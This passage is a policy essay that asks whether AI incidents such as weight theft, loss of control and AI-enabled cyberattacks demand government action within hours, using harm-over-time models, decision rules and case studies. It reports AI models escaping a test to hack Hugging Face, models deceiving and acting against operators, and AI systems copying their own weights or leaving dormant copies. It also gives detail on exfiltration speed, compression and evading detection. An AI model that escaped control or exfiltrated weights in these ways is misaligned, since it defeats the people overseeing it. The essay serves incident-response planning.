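# Whether AI Incidents Require Government Action Within Hours

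## The claim that governments have only hours

Some officials, legislators and researchers argue that a serious incident involving an advanced AI system would leave a government only hours to act. They mean incidents in which someone steals a copy of an AI model, an AI system escapes its makers' control, or an attacker uses AI to carry out a cyberattack. If they are right, someone in government needs the legal power to give orders before a court or legislature has reviewed the matter, and often before anyone outside the government has seen the evidence. That power is much harder to justify if governments usually have days or weeks.

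Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes two events in the summer of 2026 that gave the argument new force. In June, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, temporarily blocking access to them. In July, models from Anthropic's rival OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. Proposals for emergency powers followed in Washington and London, though the idea predates both events.

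### Weights, agents and the three kinds of incident

The company that trains and runs an AI model is its developer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of it and enough computers can run the model. Wasil, Smith and colleagues noted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that in some cases a thief with the weights could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The developer may take a while to notice the theft because it still has the original and nothing stops working.

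An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that operators give an agent a task, usually with some details about its environment or some rules, and let it decide how to proceed. The agent then works for hours or days with little or no further involvement from them. He also cited tests by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, in which the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

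Loss of control happens when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot promptly stop it, though definitions vary. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcomes. The choice of definition affects any discussion of a deadline, because under the stricter one an agent that its operator can still constrain is not yet out of control, and most of the useful time for stopping it comes before control is lost.

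In a cyberattack carried out with AI, a human attacker sets the goal and an agent executes much of the attack. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told a House of Lords committee in January 2026 that Anthropic had detected the first documented large-scale espionage campaign of this kind in September 2025.

These kinds of incident can overlap. The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack with no human attacker behind it in the ordinary sense. In Wasil and colleagues' theft scenario, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, runs it without proper safeguards and may then lose control of it.

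### Who makes the claim

A 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues on how well the US federal government could handle an AI emergency gives an early and detailed version of this claim. In their scenario, a developer uses a new model to do AI research. The model speeds up the research that improves it, fewer and fewer staff understand the experiments, and after a few days to a few months the system surpasses the best human scientists. They wrote that the government should use the first 48 hours after seeing the warning signs to halt further development of the system, secure its weights and convene experts in AI and national security.

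Later in the same paper, Wasil and colleagues say that the government "may only have days or weeks" to respond effectively, which is a different claim from having only hours. The 48-hour list seems more like a sensible order of work than a finding about when harm becomes irreversible. They argue for hurry because an unsecured model could spread too widely to be recalled, but they don't estimate what a government would lose by acting on the third day instead of the second.

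*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) comes closer to the strong form of the claim. It proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. Where appropriate, the agency would then coordinate emergency containment, which means stopping the harm from growing, for example by cutting off access or halting the model. The government would therefore be in charge of the response within about a day.

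Elected politicians tend to call for quick action without specifying a number of hours. When the US congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, Lieu said it would give the government a way to intervene quickly, according to a news report on his website (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026)). ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, quoting the BBC, reports that Clement-Jones has asked for British emergency powers to halt a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". The British government is more guarded. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that when agents cause serious incidents, ministers need a way to "establish quickly what has gone wrong", limit the danger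 and help the people harmed. The government was still developing its plans for doing so.

The strongest version of this claim combines points from several sources quoted here, none of which states it in full. Software copies itself in minutes and runs day and night. Once a stolen file is on a foreign server, or a runaway agent has spread to machines its developer does not own, no government order can bring it back. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes an even faster case, in which many agents automatically compete for resources and drain the energy supply or the cash in financial markets before humans can intervene. In such cases, a minister who waited for a full investigation or a judge's decision would be acting after the damage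 was done.

The deadlines in the American bills fit poorly with the claim that governments have only hours to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, another bill of July 2026, a licensed outside auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter for a possible emergency order (Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill defines such a risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", without specifying a number of hours (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about an incident (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*), and the Kill Switch Act would give them 15 (Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*). These reporting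 deadlines are only upper limits, and a frightened company may well report sooner. Still, a legislator who was sure that the first hours decide the outcome would presumably want the report within those hours.

### The view that control erodes slowly

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that loss of control would probably not be "an incident that occurs overnight". Tkeshelashvili, one of the three researchers interviewed, says that oversight has already begun to erode. She describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people outright, and later acts against their intentions, while looking normal most of the time. She wants systematic monitoring instead of "a rushed intervention in the middle of a dramatic crisis moment". The report behind the interview borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for early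 signs of a coming threat. It grades those signs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

This contradicts the claim about hours less than it seems to, because a slow build-up can end in a short emergency. The same interview uses Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." Verma, another of the researchers, explains that at Level 3 people can still change course, while at Level 4 that ability may start to fail and "you're racing against it". The institute's picture does undermine the idea that those last hours are the best time to act. Wasil and colleagues agree, since in their scenario the best moment to intervene comes before the runaway research begins.

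Neither side can settle the matter by observation yet. The institute's evidence consists of deception, evasion and similar behaviour in experiments and, more rarely, in deployed products, which does not establish how fast a future disaster would unfold. Its report also covers only loss of control, and a theft or cyberattack could be quick even if loss of control is slow.

### The argument in five premises

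Taken apart, the case for emergency power rests on five premises:

1. Much of the harm becomes unavoidable within hours of the government learning of the incident.
2. Some action available in those hours would prevent that harm.
3. Only the government can take that action or compel someone else to take it.
4. The government can neither settle the decision in advance nor leave it to ordinary procedure.
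5. Acting on what people know in those hours does better than waiting to learn more.

The conclusion is that the government needs discretionary power to act within hours.

The claim matters because speed is the usual reason for acting without a court, a legislature or published evidence. Hearings and votes take time, and so does putting evidence into a form that outsiders can check. Under the Kill Switch Act, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours of an order, so the argument about whether the order was right would come after it was issued. That sequence may be correct if the government really has only hours to act, but if it has longer, it has given up its best chance of catching a mistake for no benefit.

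All five premises also have to hold for the same incident. The argument fails if, for example, a theft makes harm unavoidable within hours, but governments can do something useful in that time only about a runaway agent. Someone who is 80 percent confident of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 percent confident of all five together. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a five percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That is a fair reason to prepare, but a broad power to give orders is only one of many ways to do so.

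The hours in the first premise begin when the government learns of the incident. No emergency order can prevent harm that happened before then. If an intruder stole the model weights a month before the developer called the government, the first hours after the call may matter no more than the hours of the following week.

Harm can also happen quickly and leave a government nothing to do about it. Wasil and colleagues write that stolen weights cannot be "unreleased", and their theft scenario covers detection and prevention but not response. The automated scramble for resources in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* might be over before an official could act. For accidents of that type, the paper recommends responses that work like circuit breakers. If these tripped automatically, as electrical ones do, stopping the accident would depend on the people who installed them beforehand.

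An AI incident may require action within hours without requiring the government to act that fast. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that an AI company can revoke or restrict access to the models causing an emergency, and that compute providers, which rent out machines, can suspend the hardware a model would need to spread. A developer doesn't need permission to halt its own model. Government action becomes necessary when the company refuses, or when the machines belong to someone with no interest in helping. Even then, a government kill switch would rely on the companies' cooperation, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) observes of the American bill.

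Even if the government must act fast, it might still not need discretion. Wasil and colleagues recommended plans with defined triggers, flowcharts and the contact details of the relevant people, and thought that the government might need its authorities in place before the emergency. A pre-authorised action, with its trigger, step and responsible person fixed beforehand, can be as quick as an improvised one and leaves much less room for abuse. The best argument for discretion is that nobody yet knows how to define the trigger. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

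It is also unclear whether officials would know enough to choose well. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, treats uncertainty about AI scenarios as a reason for "speedy response". *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post offered as an early-stage proposal, treats the same uncertainty as a reason for restraint. It proposes using the first six hours to preserve evidence, because at that stage it may be clear only that something anomalous has happened. The two approaches are compatible if the quick step causes little disruption and is easy to undo, such as suspending one account while someone copies the logs. They conflict when the only quick step is to shut down a model that many people depend on, in response to a report that may be a false alarm.

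## How to tell whether a delay matters

Whether a government has only hours to act depends on how quickly it loses the chance to prevent harm. Suppose an incident would cause a certain amount of harm if nobody intervened. Let H(t) be the share of that harm that an action would prevent if it took effect t hours after the incident began. For any given action, H(t) never rises as t increases. The response window lasts as long as H(t) is high enough for the action to prevent much of the harm.

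A government's order takes effect after four delays in a row. They are the detection lag, before anyone able to act notices the incident; the notification lag, before anyone tells the government; the decision time; and the time the order takes to work. Call their sum T. A government that takes w hours longer to decide prevents H(T + w) of the harm instead of H(T), so the faster decision saves this share of the total:

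h = H(T) − H(T + w)

Harm can spread very fast and still leave h at zero, if the spreading happens before T or after T + w.

### Delays before the government decides

Suppose a hypothetical incident goes unnoticed for ten days. Ignoring the time needed for notification and for the order to take effect, a government that decides in two days acts 288 hours after the incident begins, and one that decides in two hours acts after 242 hours. Deciding in two hours instead of two days cuts the decision time by 96 percent but the total delay by only 16 percent.

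Ten days is a plausible figure for a security breach. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system for catching and repairing an AI agent's mistakes within seconds, notes that companies often take days to months to identify and contain a conventional breach. The law can add more time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 may not set a reporting deadline when someone steals a model. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the law counts a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

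Decision time matters much more when detection is quick. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a system that analyses a suspected attack in under a minute. Human decisions and approvals then typically take up most of the response time. If detection took one hour in the invented incident, the faster decision would cut the total delay from 49 hours to 3.

### Four shapes of harm

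With a cliff, H drops to zero all at once. Suppose a thief needs six hours to copy a file, and the harm is unavoidable once the copy exists. If nobody notices for ten days, deciding in two hours does no more good than deciding in two days. If the cliff instead falls on day eleven, after the faster decision but before the slower one, the faster decision prevents all the harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* places a cliff of this kind between incidents where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". Its response plan covers only the first group, because all the useful work on the second happens before the incident.

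How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the harm doubles. Harm that doubles every hour grows about 16.8 million times in a day, while harm that doubles every three days grows by a factor of about 1.26. Some computer worms have spread at roughly the first rate and some disease outbreaks at roughly the second. Growth stops when it runs out of machines or victims. Harm that doubles hourly would probably reach that limit within a day or two, so a government that hears of it on day ten is about a week too late. A fast response can prevent more when growth is slower. With a three-day doubling time, the harm done by hour 288 is about 1.6 times the harm done by hour 242, so stopping it at hour 242 instead, a 16 percent shorter delay, prevents more than a third of the harm.

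When an incident causes harm at a steady rate, each hour of delay adds the same amount. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at the peak of one incident. Had that rate held, stopping it 46 hours sooner would have prevented about 308,000 images. That is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't create a deadline, because an hour of delay does no more harm at one point in the incident than at another.

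A flat line means that H does not fall during the delay. For example, a thief who has the file may need another month to find enough computers to run it, so an order on day twelve would stop him as surely as one on day ten. H can still drop suddenly after a flat stretch, so officials need some idea of when that will happen.

The table applies these shapes to the invented incident, with orders at hour 242 or hour 288. All its numbers are illustrations.

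| Invented pattern of harm | H at hour 242 | H at hour 288 | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff at hour 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff on day 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubling every three days, ending on day 15 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Steady flow for 30 days | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Flat line | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Nobody appears to have measured H for AI incidents, so anyone who names a number of hours is largely guessing at its shape. Medicine has better data. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,723 Dutch patients whose hearts had stopped pumping because of a chaotic rhythm. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first electric shock was associated with a 6 percent lower chance of leaving hospital alive. Compounded over ten minutes, that is a reduction of nearly half.

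The evidence is weaker for the "golden hour", the idea that injured patients need definitive treatment within 60 minutes. *Association between prehospital time and outcome of trauma patients* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2020) covered 24,365 patients in four Asian countries and found no significant link between the time taken to reach hospital and death within 30 days. Longer times were linked to disability, with the odds of a poor functional outcome rising by about 6 percent for each ten-minute delay. The shape of H therefore depends on which harm is counted. Patients who died had reached hospital sooner than survivors, after a median of 41 minutes compared with 47, perhaps because ambulance crews hurry most with the worst injuries. Records of AI incidents could be misleading in the same way if governments respond fastest to the worst incidents.

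### A rule for acting on uncertain evidence

Officials often won't know whether an alarm is true when it reaches them. Suppose that a wait of w hours would settle the question. If the alarm is true, the government will act in either case, and the wait costs it only the harm that becomes unavoidable in the meantime. If the alarm is false, the wait saves it from a needless order. It should therefore act now only if

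p × h × L > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is true, L is the loss at stake, h is the share of L that the wait makes unavoidable, and C is the loss caused by acting on a false alarm.

With the invented values p = 0.2, L = 100 and C = 10, the left side is 20h and the right side is 8, so h must exceed 0.4. Only the cliff on day eleven meets this condition. In every other row of the table, the government does better to wait, even though harm is growing in one row and continuing at a steady rate in another.

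If the action is less disruptive, so that C is 1 instead of 10, h only has to exceed 0.04, and both the growing and the steady harm justify acting at once. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, includes an option between committing and waiting, which is to run a limited pilot that provides information and leaves the large decision for later. In an emergency, a two-day freeze on a suspect agent's accounts could serve the same purpose. This works only if the freeze stops the agent, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once the restrictions lift.

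The rule becomes unreliable when the loss is catastrophic and the probability is tiny. Let L be a million and C be 10, again as an illustration. If p is one in ten thousand, the government should act whenever h exceeds about 0.1. If p is one in a million, it should never act before the facts are in. Nobody could tell those two probabilities apart on the first day of an incident, so whoever chose the estimate would in effect make the decision. A government that acted at one in ten thousand would also issue 9,999 needless orders for each useful one, and companies would probably stop complying.

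C can be catastrophic too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists shutting down power and production among its most severe measures, and acknowledges that a loss of power could threaten people on life support. If C is as large as L, acting now makes sense only if the alarm is more likely true than false, even when waiting would lose everything that acting now could save. Unlikely catastrophes are a much better argument for precautions with a small C. At a probability of one in a million, a precaution with a C of 0.1 is worth taking now once h exceeds 0.1.

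Sometimes waiting produces no new evidence. The government then has no reason to delay an order it would give later anyway, so it should either act now or not act at all. If an order costs C whether or not the alarm is true, acting now is better when p × H(T) × L exceeds C. For the growing harm in the table, that is 0.2 × 0.70 × 100 = 14, which exceeds the cost of 10, so the government should act immediately. It should wait, however, if two days would settle the facts.

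Officials who propose to wait should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and when. They would struggle to do so in an example from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), in which automated monitors raise 5,000 flags about a company's AI agents and its staff can review about 50 a week. Clearing the backlog would take nearly two years, and a two-day wait would give staff time to review about 14 flags.

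### What economists know about irreversible choices

An irreversible order needs stronger evidence than a temporary one. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, usually for decisions about land or factories. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity whose environmental damage is uncertain and irreversible. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model as a choice about a piece of land. A planner can develop the land now or leave it alone, development is permanent, and the true benefits become clear only later. Comparing the average benefits of the two choices undervalues waiting, because a planner who waits can still choose either use once the benefits are known.

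Fisher shows that this extra value is formally equivalent to the value of waiting in Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment, although the OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites later work by Traeger that treats the two as distinct but related. Either way, the value comes from what the decision-maker learns by waiting. Fisher stresses that without this learning, the option to postpone would be worth nothing.

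*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses a hypothetical factory to calculate the value of waiting before an irreversible investment. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today has an expected net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the income lost in the first year would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once. Irreversibility is therefore a weaker reason to wait when the losses from delay are larger.

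McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that for reasonable values a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the costs. That ratio doesn't carry over to emergencies, because a firm that waits mostly forgoes profit, while a government that waits may be letting the damage spread. But it is still true that an irreversible action gives up the chance to learn more first. If a government orders a company to destroy a model, C has to include the value of everything the government could not restore after learning that the alarm was false, which is much less for an order that lapses after two days.

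Irreversible harm is also a reason to hurry. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) points out that society cannot recover what it spends on cutting pollution, which favours waiting, but also cannot reverse some of the damage that pollution does, which favours acting early. Which matters more depends on the case. An emergency order against an AI developer involves the same kind of trade-off, between the permanent part of C and h × L.

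Waiting for the facts about a spreading AI agent doesn't have to mean leaving it to run. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which means expanding a technology and watching the results, from learning by waiting, which means holding it at its present scale while time passes. In the paper's model nobody can reverse an expansion, so restraint today preserves the choice of stopping tomorrow. The paper proves that a cap on the speed of expansion, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives, gives the best worst-case result whatever the company privately knows. The theory concerns the development of a technology over many periods rather than an emergency, but a government that freezes a spreading agent at its current size also keeps its options open.

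### The precautionary objection

Someone might object that governments should not wait for proof when the danger is grave. Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, when there are threats of serious and irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing ...". European courts have applied a similar idea to public health. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), their case law permits objective and non-discriminatory restrictions when studies cannot determine how large a risk is but real harm remains likely if it materialises. The paper argues that states could rely on the principle to restrict AI products that might do irreversible damage.

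In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) tested the economic case for the precautionary principle by comparing two societies that face the same risk from a substance that does damage through accumulated exposure. Only the second society expects to learn more about the risk. That gives it a reason to put off sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary, but also a reason to take care now, because its future exposure will depend on what it learns. They found that the reason for care is stronger only if "prudence" is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they save when their future becomes riskier. They call the conditions "quite restrictive but plausible", so expecting to learn more is not a general argument for acting sooner.

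The precautionary principle conflicts with the act-now-or-wait rule less than it might appear to. At p = 0.2, the rule can support action on an alarm that is four times as likely to be false as true, so it doesn't require proof. The Rio text also covers only cost-effective measures, so C still counts. And if hospitals or utilities depend on the model, a sudden shutdown may also threaten serious and irreversible damage, so precaution can support both acting and waiting. The precautionary objection is strongest against open-ended waiting, because a reluctant official can always ask for one more test. A fixed deadline would solve much of that problem.

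Gomez and colleagues offer a more specific version of precaution. They would escalate an incident before anyone has confirmed harm if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. The first condition concerns h, and the second concerns p and L. Requiring a high probability seems too strict, because escalation in their framework means bringing in other countries, which should cost far less than shutting a model down. When C is that small, a modest probability should be enough.

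## Stolen model weights

Of the three kinds of incident, theft seems to best fit the claim that governments must act within hours, because a thief needs only one complete copy of the file. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly cost $78 million and used as much computing as a single graphics chip could do in thousands of years. A thief can skip the training and needs only computers and a description of the model's internal structure, which the weights may reveal. The model's safety training offers little protection because a thief can remove it, as Thiergart (2025) noted in a talk, *Security*.

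The theft of model weights harms the public only later, when someone uses, sells or publishes the model. The table gives rough estimates for each stage of a theft from a data centre. Some thieves, such as an employee who already has access, can skip a stage.

| Stage | Plausible time | Who could notice | What someone could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Days to years | Developer, its cloud provider | The whole theft |
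| Copying inside the developer's network | Minutes to hours | Developer | The whole theft |
| Transfer out | Minutes to months | Developer, its cloud provider | The rest of the transfer |
| Storage | Minutes to hours for each extra copy | The host, if someone tells it what to look for | Everything that follows, if there is only one copy |
| Setting up computers | Hours on rented or existing machines, weeks or months for new ones | Cloud companies, chip sellers | Use on rented machines |
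| First use | The same day | Cloud companies, then victims of misuse | Use on a large scale |
| Modification | Hours to weeks | Almost nobody | Very little |
| Resale or publication | Weeks to find a buyer, minutes to publish | Police informants before a sale, everyone after publication | A sale, or a threatened publication |

### How long the transfer takes

The time it takes to transfer stolen weights is their file size divided by the network speed. RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of leading models took up terabytes of storage. Transferring 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at a billion bits a second would take 16,000 seconds, about four and a half hours.

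Thieves can steal model weights faster if they compress them first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, because they can spend time and money restoring the model afterwards. The main tests used models far smaller than today's leading ones, though there were signs that larger models are easier to compress.

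| Network speed available to the thief | 2 terabytes | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion bits a second | 27 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 billion | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 million | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 million | 185 days | 12 days |

A thief who wants to stay hidden often could not use the higher speeds, because a sudden surge in outgoing data is easy to spot. Brown and colleagues estimate that compression would cut a stealthy transfer from months to days. They assume the defender has the same chance of noticing the transfer each day. If that daily chance were 5 percent, a thief who needed 60 days would escape notice about 5 percent of the time, and one who needed four days about 81 percent.

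The case for a fast response is strongest when someone catches the theft during the transfer, but the developer is the one who has to act. It can cut the connection without anyone's permission, as can the cloud provider if the weights are in a rented data centre. Brown and colleagues treat part of a model as far less valuable than the whole, so cutting the connection three hours into the four-and-a-half-hour transfer should prevent most of the harm. A government would struggle to hear of the theft, check the report and give an order in the remaining hour and a half.

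### Why nobody can recall a copy

Getting a stolen file back achieves nothing by itself, because the developer still has the original and the thief may have other copies. The government would have to destroy every stolen copy without knowing how many there are. Two terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive, which an internet search wouldn't find. Suppose a thief has made ten copies and the police have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would find all ten only about 35 percent of the time, and even then they couldn't rule out an eleventh. The same problem would arise if an AI system copied out its own weights.

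Developers can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but they have no similar way to disable stolen model weights. If the weights were encrypted, the thief can't use them without the key. RAND recommended encrypting stored weights and using confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights while the model is running. In mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing promising but not yet ready for routine use.

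RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. The clearer case is LLaMA, which Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum as a torrent, a download that each recipient can also pass on to others. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but there was no central server to switch off. Within two weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and Stanford researchers had adapted that version for less than $600. The second case is a leak that the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

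No known catastrophe followed the LLaMA leak, and Meta released a stronger successor for anyone to download in July 2023. A leak can be irreversible without doing much damage. The first premise of the argument for emergency power is that much of the harm becomes unavoidable within hours. Whether that is true of a leak depends on what the stolen model can do as well as how fast the file spreads.

### How quickly victims notice

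Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, took documents about the company's AI chips and data centres (more than 500, according to Thiergart). According to the US indictment, he began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google discovered those uploads about 19 months later, in late December 2023. A faster decision in Washington could not have changed what he had already taken, but it could have affected whether he left the country. The indictment states that he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

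OpenAI noticed a suspected insider much sooner. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors allege that an engineer hid a recorder in an executive conference room on about 28 September 2026. Colleagues found it about two days later, and he was arrested on 9 October. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a court filing revealed his travel plans. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had seen no sign that he had taken model weights. The arrest came about nine days after the discovery, soon enough that he was still in the country.

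The closest thing to a reported theft of weights in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Fireworks discovered a break-in on 6 October, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In its first public notice three days later, the company reported access to internal secrets, such as digital keys, but no sign that account or model data had leaked (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Attackers then got in again through an outside cloud company, and Fireworks detected them on 24 October, the day they reached its development machines.

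On 9 November, 34 days after discovering its first break-in, Fireworks announced that the break-in had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts (Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026)). So a company can notice an intruder within a day and still need weeks to learn what the intruder reached. A call to officials on 6 October would probably have been about stolen keys, and nothing known then would have justified emergency powers over a stolen model.

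Theft by a state could take much longer to discover. RAND wrote in 2024 that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Publicly known cases therefore probably make detection seem faster than it is.

### What the first hours can still achieve

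Blocking a rented server can completely undo a theft if criminals have just copied the weights to it, the developer knows its address, and the criminals haven't yet made another copy. The government could ask the hosting company to suspend the account and preserve the disk, or get a warrant to seize the disk. This would usually fail, because making a second copy might take only minutes, especially between two machines in the same data centre.

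Suspending the account is still worth trying, because a mistaken suspension does little damage. To apply the rule for acting on uncertain evidence, suppose the alarm has a 50 percent chance of being true, the loss at stake is 100 and a needless suspension causes a loss of 0.1. Acting at once is then better if waiting would make more than a thousandth of the loss at stake unavoidable. However, the suspension might alert the thieves and prompt them to publish a copy they have hidden elsewhere, so police already watching the server may have a good reason to wait. The hosting company can also suspend the account voluntarily, so to act quickly, officials mostly need to know whom to call.

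Criminals who steal model weights have a reason to keep them private while they look for a buyer or demand a ransom, which may give investigators days or weeks. So far, many criminals seem to prefer stealing access to models. Greig describes "LLMjacking", in which intruders take over a company's account with an AI provider and resell its use. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and for some the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Losses grow by the hour in these cases, but the company or its provider can stop them by cancelling the stolen credentials. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an incident in April 2026 in which outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on its launch day. That access could also be cancelled, and as far as the report indicates, the outsiders did not take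 the model's weights.

Arresting an insider prevents further theft and may secure the devices that hold the only copy. It also keeps the person's knowledge from leaving the country, which matters because some secrets are much smaller than a set of weights and therefore easier to pass on. Thiergart notes that the ideas behind a model may take up only a few lines of code. An arrest requires evidence that a judge will accept, but ordinary criminal procedure was quick enough in both insider cases.

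A prompt warning lets other potential victims protect themselves. Fireworks told one customer, the software company Notion, about the incident on 2 November, and Notion then disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it held there. Four days later, Notion learned that the attackers might have reached its customers' data. Earlier warnings would have given Notion more time to act, but Fireworks may not have known enough to give them. After a theft of weights, the government could also warn other developers that the same group might target, and operators of systems that the stolen model could help attack. A warning would still be useful a week later, but the recipients would remain exposed until it arrived.

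Preserving evidence may be the best use of the first hours when someone discovers a theft late. Systems overwrite old logs, and an intruder who still has access can delete them. Copying the logs wastes little effort if the alarm is false, and without them nobody may be able to establish what was stolen. The developer can start immediately, provided its staff don't destroy traces while repairing the damage.

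Once someone has published the weights, blocking the main download sites will deter casual users and may slow the spread for a few days. It won't stop a determined group, which can find a torrent or may have saved a copy before the sites were blocked. The government would probably do more good by telling hospitals, banks and software companies what the model can do and helping them fix the weaknesses it could exploit. If the thief has only threatened to publish, acting quickly matters much more, because an arrest or seizure could still prevent the release.

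### Measures that take days or years

Governments usually need far more than a few hours to identify a foreign thief confidently enough to accuse one in public. In September 2026, three US security agencies published a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six Chinese companies that they said had been using distillation to extract abilities from American models since at least late 2024. Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, so the companies didn't need the weights. The agencies may have known privately for some time, but their public accusation came almost two years after the earliest activity they describe.

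Sanctions and diplomacy depend on that attribution. They can make the next theft less attractive, and a government that fears retaliation may use a stolen model more cautiously. But they won't get the file back, and if the thief's government promised to delete it, nobody could verify that it had. Mistakenly accusing a nuclear-armed state could do serious damage, so there is a strong reason to wait for better evidence. New laws take even longer. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* mentions a proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, part of Congress's response to distillation.

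Improving a developer's defences may be worth more than everything else on this list, although it does nothing about the copy already taken. A stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until comparable models are freely available. If that takes six months, the thief will want the next model too, and the developer has those six months to prevent a second theft.

### Denying the thief computers

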